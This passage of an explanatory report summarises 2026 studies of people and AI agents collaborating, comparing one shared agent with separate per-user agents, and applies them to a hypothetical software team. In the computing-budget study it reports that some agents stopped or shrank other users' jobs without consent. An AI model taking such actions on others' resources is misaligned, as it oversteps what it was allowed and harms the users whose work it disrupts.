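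But the study also suggests that a team whose members work with private agents could get much of the benefit of a full log more simply, by asking the agent for a summary before each handover. For one model, the median number of steps fell from 99 to 41 with the full log and to 53 with a free-form summary. The experiment involved no people and used three small open models. A stronger model might reconstruct the earlier work more easily and gain less from either method.

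### More people around one agent

A handover involves one person at a time. When several people direct the agent together, they also have to coordinate with each other.

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) simulated people working with a shared agent on 38 data-analysis tasks from archaeology. One language model played both the agent and its human collaborators, who had different expertise. The agent alone scored 0.71 out of 1. It scored 0.69 or 0.68 with one collaborator, depending on that person's expertise, and 0.63 with two. The small drops could easily be chance, but the larger team showed no benefit from its extra knowledge, even though its members did more work and sent more messages. In one session, a collaborator suggested a criterion, the agent misapplied it, and nobody checked the result.

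The researchers then had each team write down who knew what and decide who had to approve which actions. This raised the score of the three-member teams by 0.13, putting them slightly above the agent working alone. OpenClaw's Suggest setting does part of this, but it doesn't decide who should accept a suggestion. Ana's team would have to agree that Ben, who knows the payment code, approves changes to it.

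*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of twenty computer science students in ten pairs. The students solved programming problems together with one shared assistant, together with a personal assistant each, and alone with an assistant. They rated how much a partner made them feel responsible for understanding the assistant's suggestions before using them. The ratings averaged 6.05 out of 7 with the shared assistant, 2.60 with personal ones and 2.80 alone. Students also used less AI-written code when they worked with a partner. One explained that if someone was watching the prompts, they would try to understand the code first instead of just pasting it.

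That extra care would be welcome in payment code. However, the students worked for 17 minutes at a time with an assistant that gave hints and tried not to reveal whole solutions, while Ana's team would be steering an agent that edits files by itself for hours. No published experiment appears to have tested professional developers jointly steering such an agent on real work.

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) proposes that when team members each work with AI separately, the team can get stuck on judging the results together. It leaves open whether shared documents would solve this. If they would, a team might not need shared sessions.

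### One agent for everyone, or one each?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with a team in which each user had their own agent. The study used five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, and normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. In every setting, the users wanted different things from a resource that couldn't satisfy all of them.

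The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. The separate agents could send each other messages or comments.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for all | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible plan | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
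| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
| Group order or booking | One user's explicit request honoured | About twice as often | About half as often |

The separate agents failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

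In the group orders, agents usually sent the request, but the agent placing the order often acted before reading it. The message went to that agent in at least 94% of the completed runs, but was in its context in only 47% to 67% of them. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. OpenClaw's cloud workers can create a similar problem for people, because Ben's message may wait until the agent's turn is over. A team could reduce the risk by telling the agent never to write and merge code in the same turn.

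The merge queue is the closest to a software team's work. Four users each wanted a faulty change repaired and merged before a release, but they shared one or two test machines and there wasn't time for all four changes. The single agent, which saw all four requests, almost always merged the most valuable changes first, while the separate agents mostly didn't.

The researchers easily closed this gap by adding a lead agent, telling every agent the order of priority and having the lead drop the least important change. The separate agents then reached 97% of the best possible value, more than the single agent. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order of priority. In the clinic, separate agents also beat the single one after they received clearer instructions. Much of the problem was therefore missing priorities and poor follow-through, and a software team with a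 release manager may already have solved part of it.

The study also didn't test a shared session the way Ana's team uses one. Its single agent received everyone's requests in one context, and no real person interrupted it or took over. If Ana, Ben and Chen work in three sessions on one Gateway, the model has three separate contexts, even though all three would say they share an agent. The model can look up the other sessions, but it has to initiate the lookup. This setup falls somewhere between the two arrangements Paliskara and colleagues compared. When the three steer one session to fix one bug, they aren't competing for anything, so the study offers little evidence about that case.

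When agents do share a goal, having several can help. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), ten agents that posted their discoveries to a common forum scored 79.0 on one task, while the best of ten agents working independently scored 69.1. Eight of the 12 tasks showed the same pattern. Adding a managing agent made the teams worse, probably because the workers under it couldn't share discoveries with each other. A lead did help in Paliskara and colleagues' computing-budget setting.

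Whether a software team should share a session probably depends on the job. Ana, Ben and Chen have good reason to share one for the payment bug, because the history matters and Ben can approve the changes. For a dozen unrelated repairs before a release, they would probably do better with separate sessions and a written order of priority that every agent receives.
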